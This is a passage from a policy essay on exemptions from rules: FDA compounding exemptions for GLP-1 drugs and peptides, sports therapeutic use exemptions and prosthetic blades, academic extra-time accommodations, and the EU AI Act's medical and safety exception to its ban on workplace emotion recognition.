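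The agency also dropped a separate registration for telehealth platforms. This seems the more serious omission, because the new registrations apply to individual clinicians, while Done's executives set the pay, the length of appointments and the refill system. The restriction to specialists would exclude many of the prescribers Laughery described, but fees can also influence qualified psychiatrists, and Brody was one. Better data may eventually make such prescribers easier to spot. Pharmacies must start reporting these prescriptions in 2028, but the clinicians who write them don't have to until 2032.

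## Supply exemptions: compounded weight-loss drugs and peptides

Since 2022, many online clinics have sold weight-loss drugs that the FDA never approved. Compounding pharmacies mix these drugs to order, and US law exempts some compounded drugs from the approval process. The exemption applies to the drug rather than the patient, so once a drug qualifies, a pharmacy can make it for a very wide range of customers.

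### What pharmacies may copy

Compounding exists for patients whom no approved product suits, such as a child who needs a weaker dose or someone allergic to a dye. Section 503A of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 1997, exempts a pharmacy's compounded drugs from FDA approval, federal manufacturing standards and the requirement to carry adequate directions for use. The pharmacy must have a prescription for an individual patient, and it can't copy a commercially available drug "regularly or in inordinate amounts".

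FDA's *Compounded Drug Products That Are Essentially Copies of a Commercially Available Drug* (2018) explains how the agency applies that limit. A compounded drug is essentially a copy if it has the same active ingredient as an approved drug, the same route of administration, and a strength that is within 10% of the approved drug's or easily substituted for it. It is not considered a copy if the prescriber determines that a change from the approved drug makes a significant difference for a particular patient. A note such as "No Dye X, patient allergy" is enough to document this, but a lower price is not a valid reason.

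The FDA doesn't treat a drug on its shortage list as commercially available, so any pharmacy may copy it during a shortage. A patient who can't get the approved drug may well be better off with a copy than with nothing.

Congress added section 503B in 2013, after contaminated injections from a compounding pharmacy caused more than 60 deaths. It covers outsourcing facilities, which can make drugs in bulk without individual prescriptions but must follow federal manufacturing standards. These facilities may copy a drug while it is on the shortage list.

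### From diabetes to weight loss

Semaglutide and tirzepatide imitate gut hormones that raise insulin and reduce appetite. People call both of them GLP-1 drugs, after one of those hormones. The FDA approved semaglutide for type 2 diabetes in 2017, as Ozempic, and for weight loss in 2021, as Wegovy. It approved tirzepatide for the same two uses, as Mounjaro in 2022 and Zepbound in 2023.

The weight-loss approvals cover adults with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, or at least 27 if they have a weight-related condition such as high blood pressure. For someone 5 feet 6 inches tall, those thresholds are about 186 and 167 pounds. Regulators extended approval from diabetes to obesity after large trials. In one, people on semaglutide lost 14.9% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% on placebo.

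Doctors may prescribe the drugs off-label to lighter people, but insurers rarely pay for that, and Wegovy's list price was about $1,350 a month. Compounded versions were much cheaper for people paying cash. In May 2024 the telehealth company Hims & Hers began selling compounded semaglutide from $199 a month.

Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic and Wegovy, estimated in 2025 that about a million Americans were using compounded GLP-1 drugs. At $200 a month, they would spend $2.4 billion a year. Novo Nordisk was losing sales to the copies, so its estimate deserves some caution, but the trade was clearly large. Hims & Hers alone reported more than $225 million in GLP-1 revenue for 2024, most of it from little more than half a year of sales.

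The number of people who take the drugs while below the approved BMI thresholds is much less certain. Insurance claims don't include customers who pay cash, and most compounding pharmacies don't register with the FDA. Surveys of current users can't settle the number either, because someone with a BMI of 25 today may have started the drug at 32. Some sellers market "microdoses" to people who want to lose only a little weight, but nobody has a reliable national count, so the sales figures can't show how much of the growth came from cosmetic use.

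### Ending the shortage exemption

Both drugs went into shortage in 2022 because demand exceeded supply. The table, based on updates the FDA (2026) posted as the shortages ended, shows how long permission to copy each drug continued after its shortage was over.

| | Tirzepatide | Semaglutide |
|---|---|---|
| FDA declared the shortage over | 2 October 2024, and again on 19 December | 21 February 2025 |
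| Pharmacies' grace period ended | 5 March 2025 | 24 April 2025 |
| Outsourcing facilities' grace period ended | 19 March 2025 | 22 May 2025 |

Compounders sued over both decisions. After the first lawsuit, the FDA agreed to re-examine the tirzepatide shortage, so it had to declare the shortage over a second time. A federal court in Texas then refused to suspend either decision, and the pharmacies' grace periods ended on the days it ruled. Tirzepatide copies stayed on sale for five months after the FDA first declared the shortage over.

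The FDA had to forecast demand to make these decisions. It could not use current sales of the approved drugs alone, because ending the exemption would send customers of compounding pharmacies back to the manufacturers. It relied partly on the manufacturers' assurance that they could meet present and projected national demand.

Customers also had a reason to resist, because people tend to regain weight when they stop taking semaglutide. In a follow-up to the trial described above, participants had regained about two-thirds of the lost weight a year after stopping. The temporary exemption had therefore started many people on long-term treatment, and the FDA gave compounders time to wind down to avoid disrupting it. Sellers had acquired subscribers, suppliers and sterile production lines, all of which would lose value when the exemption expired.

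Volokh's account of interest groups predicts this kind of resistance, but the resistance failed in court. The sellers had more success relying on another part of the compounding law.

### "Personalised" versions

Saremi (2026), in *I'm an obesity expert and can't wait for the compounding craze to stop*, says that after the shortages ended, sellers of compounded GLP-1 drugs added another substance, usually vitamin B12, and marketed the product as personalised. He says no researcher has studied these combinations in people. Saremi treats obesity by video and has never prescribed a compounded GLP-1 drug, so he competes with the companies he criticises. Pitts (2026), in *The Vitamin Alibi*, is at least as scornful of the idea that adding a vitamin turns a copied drug into personalised medicine.

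This move made eligibility much harder to check. During the shortage, anyone could look up a drug on a public list. Afterwards, a pharmacy's right to make the drug depended on what prescribers had written about individual patients, and the FDA had said in its 2018 guidance that it generally did not intend to question prescribers' documented determinations.

Sellers could also personalise the dose. Wegovy pens have long come in doses of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.7 and 2.4 mg. Under the 10% rule, doses from 0.9 to 1.1 mg are similar to the 1 mg pen, and doses from 1.53 to 1.87 mg are similar to the 1.7 mg pen, so a 1.2 mg dose is similar to neither. The FDA could reply that a 1 mg pen and a 0.25 mg pen together come close enough to be an easy substitute, but it would have to make that argument separately for each dose.

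In April 2026 the FDA warned that it might treat a mixture of semaglutide and B12 as a copy when both ingredients were within 10% of the strengths on the market. A pharmacy could still avoid this by adding an unusual amount of B12.

The agency went further in a letter of 18 September to Empower Pharmacy, a large compounder in Houston. A Chinese-language news report by 康 (2026), *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視*, describes the FDA's reasoning. Inspectors had found some prescriptions with no individual determination of a significant difference, and others that repeated the same wording for many patients. The FDA said that adding B12 or niacinamide, another B vitamin, did not by itself establish a significant difference. It cited Empower's huge output as a sign that the claimed differences were a pretext. It also objected to telehealth platforms that steer prescribers through menus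 of preset options, even if their contracts require independent judgement.

Congress foresaw this in 1997. Its conference report said that compounding would not qualify where the significant difference was a "mere pretext", and gave the example of prescribers who are paid for writing the prescriptions. An honest doctor may find that one patient needs an unusual dose, but thousands of patients are unlikely to need the same one.

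### Enforcement so far

Most of the FDA's warnings have concerned advertising, which regulators can read without inspecting records. In September 2025 the agency wrote to Hims & Hers and other sellers about false or misleading claims. It sent 30 more letters early in 2026, some to companies that implied their products were the same as approved drugs, according to BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s*. Another 25 followed in June. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports that some sellers said their drugs came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy", although the FDA doesn't approve compounded drugs.

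A company can fix its website and keep selling the same product, so these letters do little to discourage the copying itself. The government acted faster when Hims & Hers announced a compounded GLP-1 pill in February 2026. Within about a day, the health department's general counsel referred the company to the Justice Department, and the FDA said it would restrict the supply of GLP-1 ingredients to compounders (Polsinelli, *FDA Tightens the Belt on GLP-1 Compounding, Escalating Threat of Enforcement*). The brand manufacturer also sued, and Hims & Hers soon withdrew the pill (McDermott+, *FDA declares upcoming crackdown on GLP-1 claims, importation*).

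Settlements have been small by comparison. In July 2025 the telehealth company NextMed agreed to pay $150,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it used misleading prices and fake reviews to market GLP-1 programmes. The case didn't test whether compounded drugs were lawful. Private lawsuits may go further. Eli Lilly, which makes tirzepatide, sued Empower in 2025. Customers filed a class action in November 2026 over Empower's claims that its products were personalised and clinically proven (Richards (2026), in *Empower Pharmacy class action alleges company falsely marketed compounded GLP-1 drugs*).

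Inspectors have also found safety problems. The FDA said in a warning letter, *Boothwyn Pharmacy LLC* (2026), that the pharmacy had distributed a tirzepatide mixture that failed sterility testing. At a pharmacy owned by Hims & Hers, an inspector found that production or storage areas were not free of rodents, birds and insects, according to BioSpace's *Hims & Hers’ Woes Compound as FDA Hits Company With Warning Letter*. *GLP-1 injections recalled nationwide over sterility concerns* (Betz, October 2026) reported a recall by another compounder, Apothecary Pharma.

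These cases don't show how common harm is. Regulators tend to inspect pharmacies they already suspect, which makes the trade look worse than it is. But the FDA has no contact with most 503A pharmacies and often learns of a problem only when someone complains, so it probably misses many problems.

The trade has survived all of this. *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported that at a health conference in November 2026, its defenders were still arguing that compounding improves access, lowers prices and helps patients who need a version of a drug made for them.

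### The case for cheaper copies

The argument about access is strong. Semaglutide's benefits are not just cosmetic: in a trial of 17,604 people with heart disease and a BMI of at least 27, but no diabetes, it reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20%. Many people who met the criteria for Wegovy had no insurance coverage for it and couldn't afford $1,350 a month. Both manufacturers have since cut their cash prices, probably in part because of competition from compounders, along with competition between the two companies and political pressure.

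The trials tested the manufacturers' products. A compounded drug with the right amount of the right ingredient would probably work about as well, but customers can't easily tell whether they are getting one. Saremi cites a study of online sellers that found clinicians were barely involved and some approvals took less than five minutes. The trials also enrolled people above the weight thresholds, so they provide much weaker evidence for customers below those thresholds.

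The FDA's 2018 guidance objected that compounded copies needlessly expose patients to drugs that nobody has shown to be safe and effective, and that may come from substandard facilities. It also warned that copying could discourage companies from developing new drugs, since a manufacturer has less reason to pay for trials if a compounder can undercut it without running any. Copying also weakens the incentive for makers of generic drugs, who must show that their version is equivalent to the original and let the FDA inspect their factories. Some large insurers, however, had promoted compounding by 2016 as a way around monopoly prices, according to BioPharm International.

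Much of the demand for compounded GLP-1 drugs therefore reflected unmet medical need, even though the trade eroded the limit on copying. Congress set that limit to protect drug testing and quality, which matter no matter how badly a patient needs the drug. Lower prices or wider insurance coverage would meet the need without weakening those protections, but patients who couldn't afford Wegovy in 2024 had neither option.

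### Peptides with no approved version

Semaglutide and tirzepatide are peptides, or short chains of amino acids. Gyms, clinics and websites sell many other peptides for injury recovery, muscle growth or anti-ageing. The FDA has approved hardly any of these for any use. BPC-157, for example, has a reputation for healing tendons that is based mostly on animal studies. Much of the supply comes from websites that label the vials "for research use only".

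The rule against copying doesn't restrict these peptides, because there is no approved drug to copy. But Section 503A lets a pharmacy use a bulk ingredient only if it meets a recognised quality standard, is part of an approved drug, or appears on a list the FDA keeps. The FDA has spent years reviewing candidates for that list one at a time. Frier Levitt's *The Peptide Landscape Is Shifting* describes the interim policy the FDA adopted to avoid disrupting patients' care in the meantime. Pharmacies may use candidates in Category 1, for which the FDA has found no significant safety risk, but not those in Category 2, for which it has found one.

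Several peptides were in Category 2. Under the Biden administration, the people who had nominated some of them withdrew their nominations. The FDA removed those peptides from the category and sent them to its compounding advisory committee, which recommended against them. In January 2025 the FDA stopped sorting newly nominated substances into categories.

In April 2026 the FDA removed 12 more peptides from Category 2, again because the nominators had withdrawn. This procedural step didn't make compounding them lawful, as National Law Review's *What FDA's Latest Actions Mean for Peptide Compounding* (2026) pointed out. In July the committee voted, this time narrowly in favor, on adding six of the seven peptides it considered to the list. *5 Things to Know About the FDA's Peptide Reversal* (Atta, 2026) reports that the committee had new members and overrode the FDA's own scientists, who had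 recommended against the peptides because human safety data were lacking. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wants to restore legal status to 14 of the 19 restricted peptides.

The vote was advisory, and changing the list requires formal rulemaking. But the health department has since announced that it won't act against pharmacies or doctors who compound the six peptides under certain conditions, according to RAPS's *HHS will permit compounding of six peptides ahead of formal rulemaking*. The committee is due to consider five more peptides by the end of February 2027.

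Supporters can argue that people already inject these peptides, and that a licensed pharmacy is a safer source than an anonymous website. That is plausible if existing users switch and few new ones start. Legal sale may also persuade people that the peptides work, though there is almost no human evidence that they do. It leaves much of the enforcement to state pharmacy regulators, who may lack the capacity for it (Law360's *Peptide Sales Put State Pharmacy Enforcement In Focus*).

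In the same year, the government tightened its policy on compounded GLP-1 drugs, whose ingredients have strong trial evidence, and relaxed it for peptides with almost none. The difference makes some legal sense, since GLP-1 drugs have an approved version and a manufacturer ready to sue over copies. But the six peptides now have a temporary permission of their own. If the FDA decides against listing one, it will have to take the drug away from pharmacies that have invested in it and from customers who rely on it and have no approved version to switch to.

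## Competition for an advantage: sports exemptions and extra exam time

People in a race or a graded exam compete for a limited number of medals, top marks or university places, whereas one person's weight loss on a compounded drug doesn't make anyone else heavier. If an exemption moves one competitor up the ranking, others move down, and some of them will look for an exemption of their own.

Suppose a class of equally able students sits an exam graded on a curve, so each student's grade depends only on how far their score is from the class average. Extra time adds six points to anyone's score. The table shows how students' scores compare with the average as more of them get extra time.

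| Share of class with extra time | Students with extra time, relative to average | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5.4 | −0.6 |
| 50% | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| 90% | +0.6 | −5.4 |

Extra time is worth six points in every row, so the benefit of applying doesn't grow as approvals spread. But the reason for applying shifts from gaining a lead over nearly everyone to mostly avoiding a handicap. A student who would think it wrong to seek a lead may find it acceptable to apply to avoid falling behind.

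Disabled students can lose the most when extra time spreads to other students. If a disability lowers a student's score by six points, extra time brings that student level with the class. Once everyone else has extra time too, the student is six points behind again.

### Therapeutic use exemptions

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the doping rules for Olympic sport. Its list of banned substances includes many ordinary medicines, such as insulin and ADHD stimulants, and an athlete who needs one can apply for a therapeutic use exemption. The latest version of WADA's *International Standard for Therapeutic Use Exemptions* (2025) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the athlete to show that each of these conditions is more likely than not to be true:

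- The athlete has a diagnosed medical condition, supported by clinical evidence.
- The drug is a recognised treatment for that condition, and there is no reasonable alternative that the rules permit.
- The drug won't improve performance beyond what a return to the athlete's normal health would be expected to do.
- The need for the drug doesn't result, even partly, from the athlete's earlier use of a banned substance without an exemption.

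Without the last condition, an athlete could shut down his own testosterone production with steroids and then claim a medical need for more.

The requirement about normal health partly addresses the President's Council on Bioethics' worry that treating one group gives the group just above it a claim to treatment. WADA defines an athlete's normal health as the state that athlete would be in without the medical condition. The definition doesn't compare athletes with their rivals, so approving one athlete doesn't make the next one eligible. The weakness of this definition is that nobody can observe how a sprinter with lifelong ADHD would have run without it.

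A committee decides each case, usually within 21 days. It normally has at least three physicians with experience of treating athletes, and its members must declare conflicts of interest. An exemption can last no more than ten years. The organisation that grants it must file the medical evidence in a WADA database, where WADA can review the decision. The athlete's own doctor makes the diagnosis but doesn't grant the exemption, which removes much of the temptation that paid gatekeepers face.

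WADA also gives these committees guidance on particular conditions. It accepts testosterone for men with damage to the testicles or pituitary gland, but not for men whose levels have fallen because of age or obesity. Many of the American men described earlier would therefore not qualify.

An athlete who doesn't meet the four conditions can still get an exemption after the fact if a refusal would be "manifestly unfair". For national and international competitors, WADA must agree first.

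### How many athletes hold exemptions

Very few Olympic athletes compete with an exemption. *Prevalence of therapeutic use exemptions at the Olympic Games* (Vernec and Healy, 2020) counted every entry by an athlete in an individual event at the five Games from 2010 to 2018, and found that the athlete held an exemption in 181 of 20,139 entries, or 0.9%. A later paper by Vernec, Healy and two colleagues, *Prevalence of therapeutic use exemptions at the Olympic Games and Paralympic Games* (BJSM, 2025), covered all athletes at the Games from 2016 to 2022. It found that 0.90% of Olympians and 2.76% of Paralympians had an exemption. A higher figure is to be expected among Paralympians, who have more medical conditions.

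Athletes with exemptions won medals in 21 of their 181 entries, or 11.6%, compared with 10.2% for everyone else. The ratio of the two rates was 1.13, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.65. It fell to 1.07 after Vernec and Healy adjusted for the size of each country's team, since richer countries win more medals and diagnose more illness. There is no clear advantage in the data, but a fairly large one is still possible.

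Medal rates are also a crude test of whether exemptions enhance performance, because a drug that lifted someone from twentieth place to tenth, or from the national team to the Olympics, wouldn't show up in a medal count. Vernec and Healy work for WADA, which has an interest in showing that its system is sound. Still, even if all 21 of those medals had depended on an exemption, they would be only about 1% of the 2,062 medals in the study.

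Asthma inhalers accounted for 43% of the exemptions and glucocorticoids, a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, for 22%. None was for testosterone or for drugs that boost red blood cells. At the Winter Games, the share of entries with an exemption fell from 1.7% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2018, probably in part because WADA had taken some inhalers off the banned list, so athletes no longer needed permission to use them. Exemptions can therefore become less common because the limit itself has loosened.

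### Baseball and ADHD

Major League Baseball is a better test of competitive pressure, because most of its exemptions are for ADHD stimulants, which many players without ADHD would also like to take. The league began testing for amphetamines in 2006. According to league figures discussed at a 2008 congressional hearing, exemptions for attention deficit disorder rose from 28 in 2006 to 103 in 2007.

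ADHD can't have become almost four times as common among players in a year. Some of the new applicants had probably already been taking a prescribed stimulant and had just learned that they needed permission. Others had probably used amphetamines without a prescription and wanted a legal source once the tests began.

ADHD exemptions in Major League Baseball reached 119 in 2013, according to Anderson, in *Independent program administrator issues annual report*. The 30 teams' 40-man rosters hold about 1,200 players at any time, so roughly one player in ten had an exemption. The number had fallen by about half by 2023, when Martin (2023), in *IPA's 2023 Public Report*, listed 61. It was 61 again in 2024 and fell to a record low of 54 in 2025, according to AP's *Exemptions for ADHD drugs in MLB drop to record-low 54* (2025). The 2025 figure is about 4.5% of roster places.

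Over nearly the same period, stimulant prescriptions nationwide rose by about 60%. Players had as much reason as ever to want the drugs, so stricter gatekeeping seems the most likely explanation for the fall. A single independent administrator handles all the applications. Customers of Done Global could go years without seeing a clinician, whereas a player renewing an exemption should, according to the players' union (the MLBPA), have seen the prescribing doctor at least twice since the last approval, once in the office and once in the 60 days before applying.

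But the annual reports count only approvals. Without figures for applications and refusals, we can't tell whether the administrator turned more players away or fewer applied. There is little sign that players who didn't get exemptions took the drugs anyway. In 2013 seven of the eight positive tests that led to discipline were for Adderall. In 2025 two positive tests led to discipline, and they were for testosterone and another hormone (Martin, 2025, *2025 Public Report from the Joint MLB-MLBPA Independent Program Administrator*).

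### The 2016 leak

In September 2016, hackers calling themselves Fancy Bears began publishing exemption records from WADA's database. The athletes named included the gymnast Simone Biles, who took ADHD medication, the tennis players Venus and Serena Williams, and the cyclist Bradley Wiggins. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the hack.

The records showed that these athletes had permission to use the drugs, so their use was not doping under the rules. The records couldn't show how common exemptions were or whether athletes abused them, because the hackers chose whose files to release. The leak also exposed private medical details, and the suspicion it caused may have made some athletes reluctant to seek treatment they needed.

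Wiggins's file was the most troubling. He had permission to inject triamcinolone, a strong glucocorticoid, shortly before three of cycling's biggest races, including the Tour de France he won in 2012. He said it was for a pollen allergy that worsened his asthma. The drug can also help a rider lose weight without losing much power. In 2018 a British parliamentary committee concluded that his team had used it for that purpose, within the rules. Cycling Weekly's *TUEs don’t help you win an Olympic medal, according to anti-doping study* cites the charge that Wiggins and Team Sky were "crossing an ethical line", which both denied.

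The condition on enhancement was supposed to exclude such a benefit, but a committee cannot tell from a diagnosis and a proposed treatment why a team wants a particular drug a few days before a race.

### Running on blades

Sprinters who have lost both legs below the knee run on curved carbon-fibre blades. They couldn't run without them, so the dispute is about whether the blades do more than replace the missing lower legs.

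The South African sprinter Oscar Pistorius was the first to take this question to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which settles disputes between athletes and federations. World Athletics, then called the IAAF, banned his blades in January 2008 after tests it had commissioned in Cologne suggested that he used about 25% less energy than other runners at the same speed. The court overturned the ban four months later. The federation had to prove that the blades gave him a net advantage over a whole race, and the Cologne tests had left out the start and the acceleration, where he was slow. A second group of scientists had found that he used a similar amount of oxygen to other runners. The ruling applied only to him and to that model of blade. He reached the semi-finals of the 400 metres at the 2012 Olympics.

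The federation later changed its rule so that athletes had to prove they had no advantage. The American sprinter Blake Leeper challenged the new rule, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2020/A/6807 Blake Leeper v. International Association of Athletics Federations* (2020) shows how hard this is to prove. In June 2018 Leeper ran 400 metres in 44.42 seconds, 0.48 seconds faster than the Olympic qualifying time. The federation had ruled several of his results illegal. He asked which tests to take, then waited eight months for a process that the federation had asked academics at the University of Queensland to write.

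Researchers led by Alena Grabowski at the University of Colorado tested him in several ways:

- They measured how hard he pushed off from starting blocks and how fast he moved over the first 20 metres.
- On a treadmill, they raised the speed until he could no longer keep up for 12 steps.
- They filmed him sprinting round a bend.
- They measured his oxygen use, and how long he could hold a range of fast speeds.

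Leeper was much slower than non-amputees at the start and around the bend, and about equal to them in top speed, aerobic effort and sprint endurance. Grabowski's team concluded that he would run 400 metres 1.81 seconds faster with biological legs. Subtracting that from his best time gives 42.61 seconds, well under the world record of 43.03 at the time of the case.

The Queensland academics, who acted as the federation's experts, replied that Grabowski had assumed Leeper was naturally world-class. They argued that if he started as slowly as a nine-year-old boy and still ran faster than 99.88% of elite non-disabled runners, he must have made up the time later in the race, and the blades might explain how. Both sides accepted the measurements but disagreed about how fast Leeper would have been with biological legs, which no test could measure directly.

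The court held that it was unlawful to make the athlete carry the burden of proof. The research was too expensive for most disabled athletes, and Leeper could afford his case only because he had free help. The Queensland group had suggested that he should have recruited Olympic-level runners, fitted them with devices to mimic his blades, and trained them to run on them. The federation also had a clear procedure for approving new running shoes but none for blades. The judges accepted that athletes who seek therapeutic use exemptions carry a similar burden, but saw no sign that those rules disadvantage disabled people more than others.

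Leeper still lost, because the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2020) found that the federation had proved his blades gave him an advantage by making him several inches taller than he could have been with intact legs. He switched to shorter blades, which reduced his standing height from 189.2 to 185.42 cm. But the federation's formula, which predicts natural height from an athlete's sitting height and the lengths of the thigh, upper arm and forearm, then adds 1.91 cm for normal variation, gave a limit of 174.44 cm. He was still 11 cm over, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2021) dismissed his second appeal.

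A height limit appeals to gatekeepers because anyone with a tape measure can check it, and athletes know before buying blades whether the blades comply. It is less clear how well height measures advantage. In one study of five amputee sprinters, taller blades had no statistically significant effect on top speed, though the Queensland academics rightly objected that five runners are too few to show that height doesn't matter. The formula for the limit also came from a study of white athletes. Leeper, who is Black, argued that it might not fit him. The court found no evidence that it didn't, but strongly encouraged the federation to check the formula on Black athletes.

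### Extra time at school and college

American schools make disability arrangements under two laws. An Individualized Education Program (IEP) is for a child who needs special education. The school assesses the child at its own expense, and a team that includes the parents and teachers writes the plan and reviews it every year. A 504 plan is for a student who can follow ordinary lessons but needs some adjustment. It is named after Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bans disability discrimination by institutions that receive federal money. Either plan can include extra time in exams.

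IEPs end when a student leaves high school. At college, students register with a disability office, send in a doctor's documentation and discuss what they need with an adviser. The College Board, which runs the SAT entrance exam, makes its own decisions about extra time, but since 2017 it has automatically approved most students who already get it at school. A local school's decision can therefore affect how students rank nationally.

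Selective colleges often have a high share of students registered for disability accommodations. *40% of Stanford undergrads receive disability accommodations* (Fore, 2026) puts the share at 38% at Stanford, 34% at Amherst and 21% at Harvard. The New York Times (2026) found that Harvard had reported less than 3% in 2015. The national median is 5.3%. The Atlantic reported in December 2025 that only 3 to 4% of students at public two-year colleges receive accommodations, a share that had barely changed in more than a decade.

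The Stanford figure is misleading. According to Disability Scoop's *More College Students Are Seeking Disability Accommodations. Why?*, Stanford had counted everyone who ever filled in an intake form, including students with a broken ankle and students who never received any accommodation. When it counted only students with approved accommodations, its rate for autumn 2025 fell from 33.5% to 12.5%. Other colleges count differently, and Scripps College still includes everyone who requests accommodations. Rankings of colleges by disability rate are therefore nearly worthless, although a large rise at one college over time is harder to dismiss.

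Competition can't explain all of that rise. The New York Times found that most of the 100 colleges with the largest increases weren't especially famous or selective. Pace University in New York went from 5% to 37% in a decade, and its staff are proud of its reputation for being "disability friendly".

There are signs of competitive pressure at Stanford, though. Paul Fisher, a professor who estimates that a quarter of the students in one of his lecture courses have some exam accommodation, worries that students look at each other and think "I should have one too". He doesn't regard this as deliberate cheating. Accommodations can also give students priority for housing, which is so scarce that students have traded rooms for thousands of dollars. In March 2026 Stanford stopped students with a housing accommodation from extending their priority to roommates without disabilities. The change didn't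 require disabled students to provide any more proof.

### Whom extra time helps

Extra exam time can also raise the scores of students who aren't disabled, so giving it to the wrong person can harm rivals. Researchers have measured the effect by giving disabled and non-disabled students similar tests with normal and extended time, then comparing the gains. Sireci, Scarpati and Li reviewed these experiments in 2005 and found that both groups usually improved, although disabled students improved more. The result varies by condition. In a small experiment with schoolchildren, Lewandowski and colleagues (2007) found that extra time on a maths test didn't help children with ADHD more than it helped their classmates.

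Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2004) measured how extra time per question affects ordinary SAT candidates by putting shortened sections into real sittings of the exam. Some candidates had 30 minutes for 23 verbal questions, while others had 30 minutes for 35. They compared scores on the questions both groups had answered. About 50% more time per question raised verbal scores by less than 10 points on the 200–800 scale, and a similar change raised maths scores by less than 30. Stronger candidates tended to gain more, and those scoring 400 or below gained nothing.

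These gains are modest on average, but applicants to the most selective colleges are mostly the strong candidates who benefit more. The effect also depends on how rushed the exam is. Jeremy Ney, who teaches at Columbia Business School, argued in the Education Next interview *Disability Diagnoses* that extra minutes matter most on tests with heavy time pressure, like the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Studies by the organisation that runs the LSAT have found that students who take it with extra time tend to get lower first-year grades than their scores predict. This suggests that the extra time sometimes does more than make up for a disability. WADA's condition on normal health is meant to prevent this kind of overcompensation in sport.

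### Who checks

The people who check exemption claims in sport have very different incentives from those who check them in education. A sports committee sees the full medical file, applies one set of published conditions and knows that WADA may review its decision. A college adviser often has only a doctor's letter and a short meeting to go on. Ney cited a 2013 report that about 200 colleges and universities required practically nothing more than a doctor's note for conditions such as ADHD. An adviser may face a civil rights complaint for refusing a student but probably faces no penalty for approving too readily. Ney knew of no student who had been punished for a false claim, apart from those involved in outright admissions fraud.

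Frank Worrell, an education professor at Berkeley, said that more of his students "meet the criteria for, but not the spirit of the diagnosis". Many had earned top grades in high school without help and felt they needed extra time only when their courses became harder. Under WADA's test, such a student would have to show that the difficulty was caused by a medical condition rather than by harder courses.

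Central review does not explain the whole difference between 0.9% of Olympians and 21% of Harvard students. Olympians are unusually healthy, most illnesses can be treated with permitted drugs, and a doping ban can end a career. Baseball is better evidence of the effect of central review because it concerns one condition in one group, and its numbers fell while those in the rest of the country rose.

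Central review hasn't made access equal either. In the Olympic data, athletes held exemptions in 0.3% of entries from countries with the smallest teams and 1.1% of entries from those with the largest. Vernec and Healy think athletes from richer countries are more likely to get a diagnosis. A committee that rejects weak applications still can't help an athlete who never saw a specialist.

### Wealth, stigma and the 2008 law

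The gap by income in American education is about as wide. According to Ney, 5.8% of students from the richest 1% of households get extra time on tests, compared with 1.5% from the poorest 1%. He also reports that about one student in five claims a disability in Weston, Connecticut, where the median household income is $220,000. That is eight times the rate in nearby Danbury, where the median is $83,000.

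The gap in such figures could come from poor students missing out, although critics often treat it as proof that rich families buy an advantage. Some surely do, and Ney described doctors in wealthy areas who charge $6,000 for an assessment. If 5.8% is the right rate for everyone, 43 of every 1,000 students from the poorest households lack extra time they should have, whereas if 1.5% is right, the same share of the richest have extra time they shouldn't. Disability is more common among poor people, so it is very unlikely that only 1.5% of the poorest students need help. Counts of 504 plans can exaggerate the gap, however, because poorer children are more likely to be in special education, where an IEP may already give them extra time.

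Some of the growth follows from Congress's open decision in 2008 to broaden the legal definition of disability. The Supreme Court had read the old definition so narrowly that people who controlled a condition with medication could lose protection. The new law listed reading, concentrating and thinking as activities that a disability can limit, and it required courts to ignore the benefits of medication when judging how limited a person is. Students who qualify under this definition aren't abusing it, even if they wouldn't have qualified in 2007. But Congress wrote the definition mainly to prevent discrimination, and it works less well as a test of who should get more time than their rivals.

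Falling stigma is harder to measure. Katy Washington, who leads the Association on Higher Education and Disability, told its members that people had long dismissed students with invisible disabilities as lazy. If falling stigma made students more willing to come forward, the numbers would rise at every kind of college. The increase at places like Pace fits this explanation, but the flat rate at community colleges fits it less well, unless their students can't afford an assessment or don't know they can ask.

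Another change removed a reason not to request extra time. Until 2003 the College Board marked scores from exams taken with extra time, and admissions officers could see the mark. It exposed disabled students to prejudice, and there were good reasons to remove it. But it had also deterred people who wanted only an advantage, and no other deterrent replaced it.

Students with accommodations still face stigma, and suspicion of abuse can add to it. Antonio Milane, a Stanford student with cerebral palsy, has heard classmates complain about students with accommodations "taking all the rooms", and some have told him he did well on tests only because of extra time. Emily Ocasio, who has severe allergies and several chronic conditions, grew tired of explaining her medical history whenever someone asked how she got her room. When students get accommodations they don't need, others are more likely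 to face such questions.

Worrell expects colleges to give up judging most of these cases. He imagines harder exams in which every student has the maximum time. That would make sense wherever the exam isn't meant to test speed, since the time limit then protects very little. WADA did something similar when it stopped requiring exemptions for some asthma inhalers. Giving everyone the maximum time wouldn't work for exams that test speed on purpose, and some students would still need other help. Milane also needs a note-taker, which Stanford at first told him it couldn't provide.

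## Medical and safety exceptions in AI law

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, exempts certain purposes, whereas sports committees and disability offices judge one person at a time. The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The seller of the software usually states what it is for, and so has a good deal of influence over whether the exception applies.

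Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* says the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act didn't include the ban on emotion recognition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says two EU data protection bodies had called for a ban with exceptions for "certain well-specified use-cases, namely for health or research purposes". Legislators kept the exception for health, added one for safety and left out the one for research, which other parts of the Act cover.

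### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans selling, putting into service or using an AI system to infer a person's emotions in a workplace or education institution, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the third condition broadly. A workplace can be a shop floor, a car or a video call, and the ban protects job applicants, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. Education includes vocational schools and admissions tests. The ban singles out these places because workers and students are in a weak position to refuse.

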